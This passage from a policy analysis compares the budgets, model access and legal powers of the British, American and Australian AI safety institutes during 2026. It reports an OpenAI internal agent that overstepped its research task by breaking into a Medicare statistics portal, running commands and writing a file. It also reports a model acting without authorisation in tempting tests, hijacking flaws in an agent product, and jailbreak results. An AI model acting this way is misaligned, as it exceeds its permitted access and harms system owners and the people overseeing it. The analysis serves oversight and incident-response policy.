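We would expect this pattern if money bought access, but it can't show that money was the cause, because Britain has the largest budget and also started first. The table has no country that spends, say, $30 million a year, so it can't show whether useful access requires a budget close to Britain's or a far smaller one.

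Britain started early, testing unreleased models when hardly any other government could, and companies got used to working with it. But a head start of a few months over Japan and Singapore, and of a year over Canada, doesn't seem enough to explain the difference in April 2026. How Britain used that time probably mattered more. By May 2024 it had over 30 technical staff, while the Japanese institute has about 23 staff even now.

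*The founders' contacts.* The institute originated in a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the institute and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of the $900 billion it was approaching by May 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. People with these connections can get a reply from the companies.

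Their contacts probably explain why the companies made promises so early. They explain less of what happened later, because Anthropic still gave the institute access to Mythos after Sunak lost office in 2024. The effects of money and contacts are also hard to separate, since Britain hired several of the people who had the contacts. Another government could hire former OpenAI staff, but it couldn't recreate the conditions of the 2023 meeting, when the companies were much smaller and wanted governments to take them seriously.

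*Intelligence links.* Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in May 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and other staff also came from the intelligence services. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, a change that Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, presented as part of safeguarding national security. A company that hands over a model able to break into networks will want to be sure that the testers can keep a secret, and GCHQ's involvement must help reassure it. But membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance isn't enough to secure access. Canada is a member and had an institute by 2024, yet it didn't get Mythos.

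The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* notes that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and that OpenAI and Anthropic have significant offices there. This may well explain why Google DeepMind was the first to cooperate, and why it signed a research agreement with the institute in December 2025. Location is a weaker explanation for access to Mythos, because Anthropic's headquarters are in San Francisco. The institute announced an office there in May 2024, so a government can get some of the benefit of being close to the companies by paying rent and a few salaries.

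None of these explanations is sufficient alone, but each is probably partly right. A middle power that started spending £60 million a year would get the staff and the equipment, and perhaps some of the contacts, but it would be unwise to expect the same access as Britain.

### Six weeks without access

Comparing Britain with itself over time avoids much of this problem, since its history, contacts and location don't change from month to month. In the autumn of 2026, the institute lost access to new American models and then regained it, while its budget stayed at £60 million a year.

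A warning had come in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street lobbied the White House for an exemption.

On 1 September, Anthropic published *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next model, which came in two versions. Fable 5.1 was for general use and had safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cyber security. Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser restrictions, for vetted users only. The British institute didn't get Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic did let METR, a research nonprofit in California, do outside testing for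 the same report.

Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute again wouldn't get to test them. The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a senior official as saying this was "because they're American companies" and reported the official's claim that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, the US government must either have finished its own review of Mythos very early in April or have made an exception for Britain.

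The White House dropped the request in October, the Telegraph reported on the 11th. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news. Butcher attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. The day after the Telegraph's report, the Cabinet Office confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

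During the interruption, which lasted about six weeks, the institute could still have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer. It would have learned how well the safeguards hold, but much less about what the model can do when someone gets past them, which is what a government most needs to know before an attack.

What the White House wanted, not money, decided both the loss and the recovery of access. The institute had the same staff, skills and budget in September as in August, and the extra £120 million came 13 days after the reversal was reported. This supports Anton Leicht's view that middle powers depend on Washington, and it weakens any promise to a treasurer that A$100 million will buy early access.

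The budget may have helped to win the access back. Narayan could tell the Americans that British testers find faults in American models and report them to the companies, so shutting them out makes Americans less safe too. A minister whose institute had never found any faults couldn't have made that argument. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet published an account of the talks confirming it. A country with a weak institute might also have succeeded by offering something else, such as intelligence or a trade concession.

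The episode also complicates the case for legal powers. If a British law had required companies to submit their models for testing, Anthropic would have faced a British order to hand over Mythos 5.1 and an American request not to. The law might have kept the model off the British market until the institute had tested it, but it couldn't have forced the United States to let the model leave the country.

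The institute should keep some of its work independent of Washington's permission. It can study models that anyone may download, including the Chinese ones, because no foreign government can take those away once they are public. It can also improve its tests between releases, so it needs less time with a new model when access returns.

### Company credits for a biosecurity lab

The October 2026 package included a deal in which public money and access to models came together openly. The government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out what the companies will add:

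| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| British government | £100m |
| OpenAI | £100m in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | up to £100m in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | research collaboration; it "will look to provide" trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British life sciences company | access to its biological models and expertise |

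Each pound from the government nominally attracts up to two pounds from OpenAI and Anthropic. HM Treasury calls the companies' credits a vote of confidence in Britain. The true ratio is likely to be lower because, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, the companies contribute credits and model access rather than cash. If serving the models costs a company 30% of the list price, £200 million in credits costs the two companies £60 million, which leaves the government as the largest contributor.

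The value of the credits to the lab depends on how much it can use. If it employs 100 researchers and wants to spend all the credits in four years, each researcher would have to use £500,000 worth a year, or about £2,000 every working day. That may be possible if they run large numbers of AI agents day and night. If they can't find a good use for that much, part of the £200 million has no value to the lab.

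It is also unclear how much of this the public money attracted. OpenAI will provide access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. If that programme would have served British scientists anyway, the government shouldn't count all of OpenAI's contribution as a result of its £100 million. The access matters more here than the credits, because a company's safeguards normally block the most sensitive questions in biology, and a lab working on defences against a pathogen needs to ask some of them.

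The arrangement could create a conflict of interest, though a less direct one than if companies paid the British institute to test their models. The lab mainly works to find pathogens and help develop medicines, but it also studies biological risks that advances in AI make possible. If its scientists found that an OpenAI model had made a dangerous experiment much easier, they would have to decide whether to publish that finding about a company that provided a large part of their resources.

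The lab will also help the British medicines regulator decide how to regulate AI-designed medicines. Several of the lab's partners have money at stake in those rules, since Basecamp Research works in AI-driven life sciences and the big AI companies hope to sell models to drug developers. This can matter even if nobody behaves badly, because researchers who use two companies' models every day will know those models' strengths best and may come to think of them as the normal way to do the work.

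The government plans to run the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and says more details about the committee will follow. The launch announcement has no rules on conflicts of interest. This is odd, because Hogarth gave up an Anthropic stake that would have made him a fortune to avoid a conflict at the institute.

A few contract terms would deal with most of the problem at little cost. The companies could commit the credits in advance, so that they can't cut them after an unwelcome result. This matters most for Anthropic, which has promised "up to" £100 million. The lab could keep the right to publish without the companies' approval, except where publication would help an attacker. People who advise the regulator could stay out of negotiations over credits. The lab should also keep enough cash to buy access to other companies' models, or to run downloadable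 ones on public computers.

Contracts with the companies can't remove the risk of further US restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and twice in 2026 the US government restricted what foreigners could do with their newest models. A third restriction could leave the lab with its £100 million, its staff and a large balance of credits for models it wasn't allowed to use.

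## Money or jurisdiction? The United States record

The US government can cut Britain off from American models, but it spends very little on testing them. Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The centre has still tested several of the same new models as the institute, although it should see far fewer if access depended mainly on money. In June 2026, a letter from the centre's parent department led Anthropic to withdraw two models from the market. The obvious explanation for both is jurisdiction, a government's legal authority over companies whose offices, staff and computers are on its territory.

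### A $10 million centre

Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That $10 million is about half a percent of NIST's total funding of $1.85 billion. The centre had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

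The $10 million is one dollar in every 700,000 of the roughly $7 trillion in federal spending. With the centre's loan included, the share is one dollar in 470,000. Australia spends one dollar in 98,000, and critics call its budget tiny.

The centre does not disclose its headcount, but the White House's 2027 budget request allows a rough estimate. The request would add about $16 million and 34 staff, or $472,000 per post, including computing and other costs. At that rate, the present budget pays for about 23 people. The true number could be closer to 40 if much of the new money is for computing. On either estimate, Britain has at least twice as many technical staff.

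This small team has produced some good work. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with Britain in 2024, and it also examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two new security flaws in the product. An attacker could combine them with a known way of manipulating AI agents to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

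The same month, the centre published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This finding is useful but has little to do with jurisdiction, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The Australian institute could have run the same tests without permission from the US or Chinese government.

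The models the centre has tested lately are harder to identify. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking in August why it had stopped.

### The attempts to raise the budget

In April 2026, 26 organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee asking for more money for NIST and the centre. The signatories of the letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), included the software company Workday and a software industry association as well as AI safety groups. They named no sum. Others did:

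| Proposal | Money for the centre | Fiscal years | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act | $10m | 2027 | proposed in April 2026 |
| White House budget request | $27m–$28m | 2027 | Congress was still working on the 2027 budget in mid-November |
| Jay Obernolte's bill to give the centre a legal basis | $20m a year | 2027–2032 | passed the House science committee on 25 June |
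| Obernolte's amendment to that bill | $100m a year | 2027–2032 | withdrawn the same day |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100m a year | 2027–2029 | discussion draft of 4 June |

Official documents give slightly different totals for the White House request. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) shows the centre growing from $11 million to $28 million, while the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives $27 million. The gap is about the size of some routine adjustments that the committee counts separately.

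The request would more than double the centre's budget while cutting NIST's by 54%. Two thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added. Excluding those projects, NIST would lose 28%. NIST's biotechnology work would lose $19 million, more than the centre would gain. That trade fits poorly with the government's concern about AI-assisted bioweapons, because judging whether a model's instructions would work requires knowledge of biology.

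The House Appropriations Committee finished its bill in May, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, well above the White House request, but does not mention the centre.

The other proposals in the table would *authorise* spending, which only permits it. The centre gets no money until Congress appropriates it in a separate law, usually each year. Even with $100 million authorised, a future Congress could appropriate only $10 million. Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* therefore overstates the effect of the Great American AI Act by describing it as making the centre independent of the yearly budget.

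Members of both parties supported a larger sum. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, a Republican, called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. The committee's Republican chairman also wanted more, and its senior Democrat said she would have backed the $100 million amendment. Obernolte withdrew that amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew one that would have removed a cap on hiring technical experts.

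In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn much more at a company, and suggested bringing them in for limited tours of duty. Obernolte replied that the right figure was probably close to $100 million a year. That is within the Federation of American Scientists' estimated range for running an enlarged centre, and would be slightly more than Britain's present budget.

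The main objections to the $100 million draft concern its effect on state AI laws, which it would override for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Tech Jack Solutions expects state attorneys general, state legislators and advocacy groups to fight the override. They have good reason to scrutinize it. If it covered the Illinois audit law, for instance, it could block the first compulsory audits in 2028, and the country would lose a legal requirement while gaining better-funded voluntary testing.

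Lieu's proposal has no such conflict, but it adds no power. Under the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), companies would not have to share any data with the centre, and no agency could use what they did share to regulate them. By September, some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

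### Access by order

The White House moved faster than Congress, and at almost no cost. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking officials to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). A company could let the government examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to a clause quoted by the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

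The centre isn't in charge of this scheme. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying, decides which models the scheme covers. The decision is based on classified tests of what a model can do in cyber security.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the ban on foreign nationals that made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The ban even covered foreign employees of American companies and security experts in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

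The department relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that no government had previously enforced them to control access to an AI model. Tech Policy Press reported that a second letter, on 26 June, let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

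A bigger testing budget played no visible part in these events. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the first letter came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the weakness was narrow and that the risk was no greater than with models already on sale.

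Good testers could help settle that factual dispute by trying the same method on Fable 5 and its competitors and comparing the results. If the government ran such a comparison before it acted, it didn't publish the findings. It had the power to stop the models under export controls, but those controls provided no evidence about whether doing so was sensible.

They also gave companies a strong reason to accept the "voluntary" scheme. A developer that refuses to show the government a model now knows that the Commerce Department may restrict the model after release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. This is probably the best American example of influence that money doesn't explain.

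The influence may not last in this form. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law lets the government decide who may use a model. Anthropic complied, so the June dispute ended without a court ruling, and the next company might sue.

The power is also easy to misuse. Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that a government with the power to approve models would start with safeguards against cyber weapons and end up judging a model's opinions. The White House's budget request gives this worry some support, since $5 million of the new money for the centre is for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that protects "free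 speech and American values". Clear legal limits on what the government may ask for would help more than a larger budget.

A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if the US government could switch it off. Each use of this power therefore gives other countries a reason to buy models it does not cover.

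### What the centre can't do with so few people

The most obvious limit is the number of models it can examine at once. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September. If a thorough test takes 20 people ten working days, as in the estimate for Britain, testing all three would take 600 days of work. A staff of 23 can do about 480 days of work in a 30-day access window, even if they do nothing else. With the 34 extra posts in the White House request, they could do nearly 1,200.

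The shortage would also affect other countries. If the White House again insisted on testing new models before the British institute could, any American delay would hold up the British tests too. There is no public evidence that a lack of American testers prolonged the interruption in the autumn, but it could prolong the next one if Congress kept the centre small.

The centre would also need more people to check whether companies keep their promises. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would check compliance. Checking would mean retesting models after each update, which is much more work than a single test before release.

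Some of the centre's troubles have little to do with money. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In the autumn the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being close to the president will bring it more money.

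Publishing a finished report costs little, so the silence since the summer looks more like a decision than a shortage of staff. If so, $100 million would buy more tests that the public never sees. Congress could require something in return for any increase, such as a yearly public summary that leaves out details useful to attackers.

### What a middle power can learn from it

The United States record shows that jurisdiction can secure access without a large budget. It is weaker evidence that jurisdiction explains all of the centre's access, because the 2024 tests came before the export controls, and Britain took part in them with no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies may simply have wanted outside testers. A request from Washington is harder to refuse than one from London, but the companies may have been unlikely to refuse either.

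The centre's $10 million also understates the American budget, because it covers only one of several offices the government can call on. The NSA has its own experts and equipment, and its spending on testing AI models is secret. A fair comparison with Britain would include that money, and might show that the United States spends as much or more.

A middle power can't get the same result by sending the same letter. If Australia had sent it to Anthropic in June, the company could have complied by blocking Australian users, and everyone else would have kept both models. The US letter applied to Anthropic's foreign employees and its customers around the world. The EU's powers lie in between, because they depend on access to a large market.

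Countries with their own AI companies have a little of the jurisdiction over developers that Washington has. France could demand early access to Mistral's models, and South Korea could demand the same from its own developers. That would be worth doing, but neither government would learn from it what the leading American models can do.

For those models, a government without jurisdiction has to offer something in return, such as skilled testers or useful findings, which cost money, or a diplomatic favour. The American record therefore gives Australia no reason to think that $10 million, or $5 million, will buy it the same access as the US centre gets for that money.

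The United States record doesn't show that a large budget would be enough, either. Britain has a large budget but lacks jurisdiction, and the White House could still shut it out. American civilian testers have too little money to make full use of their country's jurisdiction. If Congress does give the centre $100 million, comparing how many serious faults it finds before and after would provide the best evidence yet of what money adds when testers already have access.

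## How small is too small? Australia's institute

Australia's institute started two years after Britain's and America's and gets an average of A$7.5 million a year. Australia has neither Britain's budget nor America's jurisdiction over AI companies. If an institute this small can do something useful, many other middle powers could afford one too. The institute also faced an early, unplanned test when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

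### From a promise in Seoul to a branch in Canberra

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia promised to set up an institute, but it took 18 months to announce one. Tim Ayres (2025), the minister for industry and science, told reporters in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* that it would have "all the capabilities that it needs". According to Dudley-Nicholson, the institute replaced a planned advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails for AI. So the government gave up a plan for rules in favour of expertise, though a year later it wanted both.

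Australia funded its institute in the mid-year budget update. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a set of ministerial papers released under freedom of information law, puts the funding at A$29.8 million over four years from 2025/26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. The Senate heard a four-year total of A$29.9 million.

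The institute's budget averages A$7.5 million a year but varies over the four years. It had A$3.5 million in the first year, which leaves A$26.4 million for the next three, or A$8.8 million a year. Britain's budget is about 14 times that, so the usual multiple of 16 slightly overstates the gap from the second year on. In 2029/30 the institute's budget falls by about 10%, to the permanent A$7.9 million. If wages rise by 3% a year in the meantime, its purchasing power falls by closer to 15%.

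The institute is a branch inside a division of the industry department. The ministerial papers list three functions for it. It monitors what advanced AI can do and tests some systems itself. It shares the results with agencies and regulators and tracks whether they act on them. It also works with researchers and foreign governments on how to make AI safer.

Four teams divide this work. One looks for emerging risks, one runs technical tests, one advises agencies and deals with the intelligence services, and one handles requests from regulators and follows up on what they do. Only one of the four mainly tests models, although Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, called the institute "a national testing capability" in July 2026.

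According to the papers, the institute enforces nothing, has no statutory powers and offers no advice service to the public. Businesses mostly hear about its findings from the National AI Centre, a separate body that promotes the use of AI.

The department planned to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. It intended to hire technical experts first, but under ordinary public service rules. It warned that recruiting staff and buying computer systems would take several months. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the air force's work on AI, became head of the institute.

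By July the institute had begun two research projects with Australian partners, described in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). One, with the Gradient Institute, is on the risks that arise when AI agents interact with each other. The other, with CSIRO, the national science agency, is on making AI systems act in line with their users' goals. Both are sensible choices for a small team because neither depends on early access to an unreleased model.

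### Pocock and Ayres

At a Senate committee hearing in the first half of 2026, independent senator David Pocock asked Ayres why Australia's institute would get so much less money than those in Britain and Canada, and why the government hadn't publicly announced Conroy's appointment. He said the government was "really out of step with most Australians when it comes to AI".

Ayres called the money a "substantial investment". He said the institute was only one of three parts of a national plan, that it sat inside a department much as the British and Canadian institutes do, and that it would get stronger over time. He was confident that his department could give him frank advice.

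Pocock's stronger comparison is with Britain, because testing a model costs about the same everywhere. An institute with a fourteenth of the money can do roughly a fourteenth of the testing. He could also have quoted Ayres's promise from November. If the institute has all the capabilities it needs, the minister should be able to list them and show that the budget covers them.

From its second year, Australia's institute costs slightly more per head of population than Canada's. Its budget is then A$8.8 million a year (about US$5.9 million). Canada's institute gets about US$7 million a year, but Canada has nearly 50% more people.

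Ayres also had a good answer on the first-year figure, though Dudley-Nicholson's report doesn't include it. The government funded the institute almost halfway through the financial year, so spending A$3.5 million in the remaining six or seven months is a rate of more than A$6 million a year. A body that is still recruiting would struggle to spend much more than that well. The permanent funding also helps with recruitment, because a specialist deciding whether to leave a university job can see that the institute won't close in 2029, whereas staff at the US centre depend on what Congress appropriates each year.

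His promise that the institute would grow is harder to defend, and Pocock was right on this point. The budget his government approved rises once, after the start-up year, and then falls. Staff get better with experience, so the institute could improve even if its funding stayed flat. But it can't take on more work for long without more people, and the published figures include no money for them.

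### What A$7.5 million buys

The institute's headcount is undisclosed, so we can only estimate what the money would pay for. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to be realistic for a secure government team in Canberra.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 10 people at A$300,000 | A$3.0m |
| Other staff, including the head | 12 people at A$200,000 | A$2.4m |
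| Computing | about 30 rented AI chips, running all year | A$1.0m |
| Use of companies' models | 12 models at A$33,000 each | A$0.4m |
| Outside research, travel and training | | A$0.7m |
| **Total** | | **A$7.5m** |

The A$300,000 for a technical specialist includes about A$180,000 in pay. The rest covers pension contributions, office space, secure IT, vetting and a share of the department's administration. The chips cost US$2.50 an hour each. Thirty are enough to run one or two copies of a very large downloadable model for testing, but far too few to train one.

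The estimate of ten testers may be too optimistic. The British institute spends about £600,000 per member of technical staff, including computing, grants and overheads. At that rate, A$7.5 million would support six. The White House's request for the US centre works out at US$472,000 per post, which would give Australia 11 people in total rather than the 22 in the table. But if the three advisory and monitoring teams had six people instead of 12, the savings would pay for four more testers. A range of six to 14 technical staff seems fair.

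If a thorough test takes 200 days of work, as assumed earlier for Britain and the United States, ten people working 220 days a year could complete 11 tests a year if they did nothing else. They also have to build the tests, advise other agencies and do research. If that takes half their time, they can test five or six models a year. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three on a single day in September 2026, and testing those would have taken the whole team 12 weeks of full-time work.

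The budget for model use is less of a constraint than it looks. If one attempt at a long task costs US$20, A$33,000 pays for about 1,100 attempts per model, which is enough for more than 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks.

Narrower tests would suit this team much better. Three people could spend two weeks finding out whether a model helps with scams aimed at Australian pensioners, or whether an agent respects the access limits on a government website. Each test would take 30 person-days, so the team could run about 36 a year in half its time. It would also have enough expertise to read British test results critically and tell a minister what they mean for Australia.

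A$7.5 million is probably too little for a general testing service but enough for a specialised one, and the institute risks trying to be both. Weatherall reports that Conroy plans to address frontier risks as well as harms already affecting Australians, with particular attention to the most vulnerable. Both aims are worthwhile, but fraud, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and loss of control over AI agents need quite different tests, and ten people can't become expert in all of them.

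Doubling the institute's budget would triple its technical team, because the institute wouldn't need a second head or many more people to deal with regulators. If it spent A$1.5 million of the extra A$7.5 million a year on computing and model use, the rest would pay for 20 more testers. This is a better argument for an increase than the comparison with Britain, but it supports a much smaller increase than Kate Chaney's A$100 million a year. It also assumes the institute can find the 20 people. Paying the first ten as much as the British institute's best-paid specialists, about A$290,000, would cost an extra A$1.1 million a year, if public service rules allowed it.

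### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the clearest account of what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting form, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

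There was a long delay, although the breach did little damage. It happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

| What happened | Date in Canberra | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
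| Services Australia sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office and the AI safety institute hear of it | about 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI sent its message to an address that the public can use to report security problems and that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The company later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

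### Would a richer institute have known sooner?

Eighty-three of the 92 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government. The company discovered the incident only when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To shorten those 83 days, an institute would have needed access to OpenAI's internal systems or a way to detect the agent in the systems it was acting on.

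Services Australia was responsible for detecting the agent on its website. Even an institute with A$100 million a year wouldn't normally monitor another agency's web traffic. Better security at Services Australia might have kept the agent out, regardless of what anyone knew about the model. Anton Leicht wants governments to buy this kind of protection. The 2026/27 budget gave Services Australia A$160.4 million for cyber security, more than five times the institute's four-year funding, although it could have spent little, if any, of that by 19 June.

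Testing would probably not have revealed this breach. The agent was an internal system, and companies that allow pre-release testing normally hand over a nearly finished product. The event may also have been very rare. If an agent does something like this once in a million runs, the Australian institute's 1,100 attempts would have had about a 0.1% chance of producing it. An institute that could afford 16 times as many attempts would still have had a chance below 2%.

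Good testers can find such behaviour much more easily, though, by building situations that tempt a model to break in. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 such tests in Britain. With more money, the Australian institute could have done similar work on systems like the Medicare portal and warned agencies what to expect. But its in-house testing was due to start only seven weeks before the breach, so even a much larger budget would have helped only if it had come a year or more earlier.

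An institute with good contacts at OpenAI might have received the news directly instead of through Services Australia, which would have saved up to nine days out of 92. At almost no cost, the government could give every AI company one telephone number and tell government agencies to pass any such report to the institute the same day.

Those nine days also matter to the budget debate, because the institute's staff could have helped in the first week, even with a small budget, if anyone had told them. The review that followed, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that officials were unsure how novel the incident was, and so the government was slow to consider what it meant for policy. The institute exists to answer questions such as whether an AI agent has done something new.

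A duty to report would have done more. If the law had required OpenAI to report the incident within three days of its security team recording it, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. The company apparently hadn't noticed the incident for the first 54 days, and only a duty to monitor agents could have shortened that period. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet.

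The incident therefore supports the case for legal powers more than the case for a bigger budget, but expertise is still necessary. After OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, Services Australia's security team needed four more days and help from the agency's penetration testers (people who break into systems to find their weaknesses) to confirm that the problem was real. A reporting law will bring in many more such messages, some vague or trivial. If companies sent 50 a year and each took ten days of work, assessing them would occupy more than two people full time, a fifth or more of the technical team in the estimate above. The Lowy Institute's *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*, published in October, treats the capacity to detect and report misbehaviour as a realistic goal, unlike slowing AI development.

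### What the inquiries asked for

The rapid review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them in November. Accepting several of them commits it only to considering measures, such as compulsory reporting of AI incidents and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. The review called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method, but its cooperation since then constructive.

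Its first recommendation is closer contact with AI companies, including staff exchanges. For a small institute, this could be a cheap way to learn how companies work, if the staff it lends out return. An institute with ten technical staff loses a tenth of its technical capacity whenever one of them takes a job at the company.

The second recommendation is to keep encouraging AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them. Australia would be trying to gain some of the jurisdiction that Washington already has. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney, and Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Australian government in April 2026 to explore operations there.

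A company has more leverage before it builds, because it can still go elsewhere and the government has to attract it. Computer Weekly cites a report that Anthropic warned its planned investments depended on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations. Once the buildings and power connections are in place, leaving is expensive and the government can ask for more. A government that wants access to models would do well to write it into the first agreement, because companies that fear later demands may not build at all.

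A committee of both houses of parliament, less than two months old, proposed something similar in early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it recommended that companies wanting to train models in Australia should first have to agree to show new ones to the security agencies early. That would give Australia a legal claim to see some models, but only those that companies choose to train there. The recommendation also leaves open whether the industry department's institute would see them.

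The committee also wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. Someone in that position might have heard about the Medicare breach in August instead of September. Placing two experts in each of five companies, at perhaps A$500,000 each for pay and living costs in places like San Francisco, would cost A$5 million a year, two thirds of the institute's average budget. The companies would have to agree, or a law would have to make them. Kwon told the same committee that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, a much smaller concession than accepting permanent observers.

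### A regulator without a published budget

On 10 November, Albanese announced that Australia would have an AI safety regulator. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that all frontier AI companies operating in the country would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and regular disclosures about each company's safety and security framework. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

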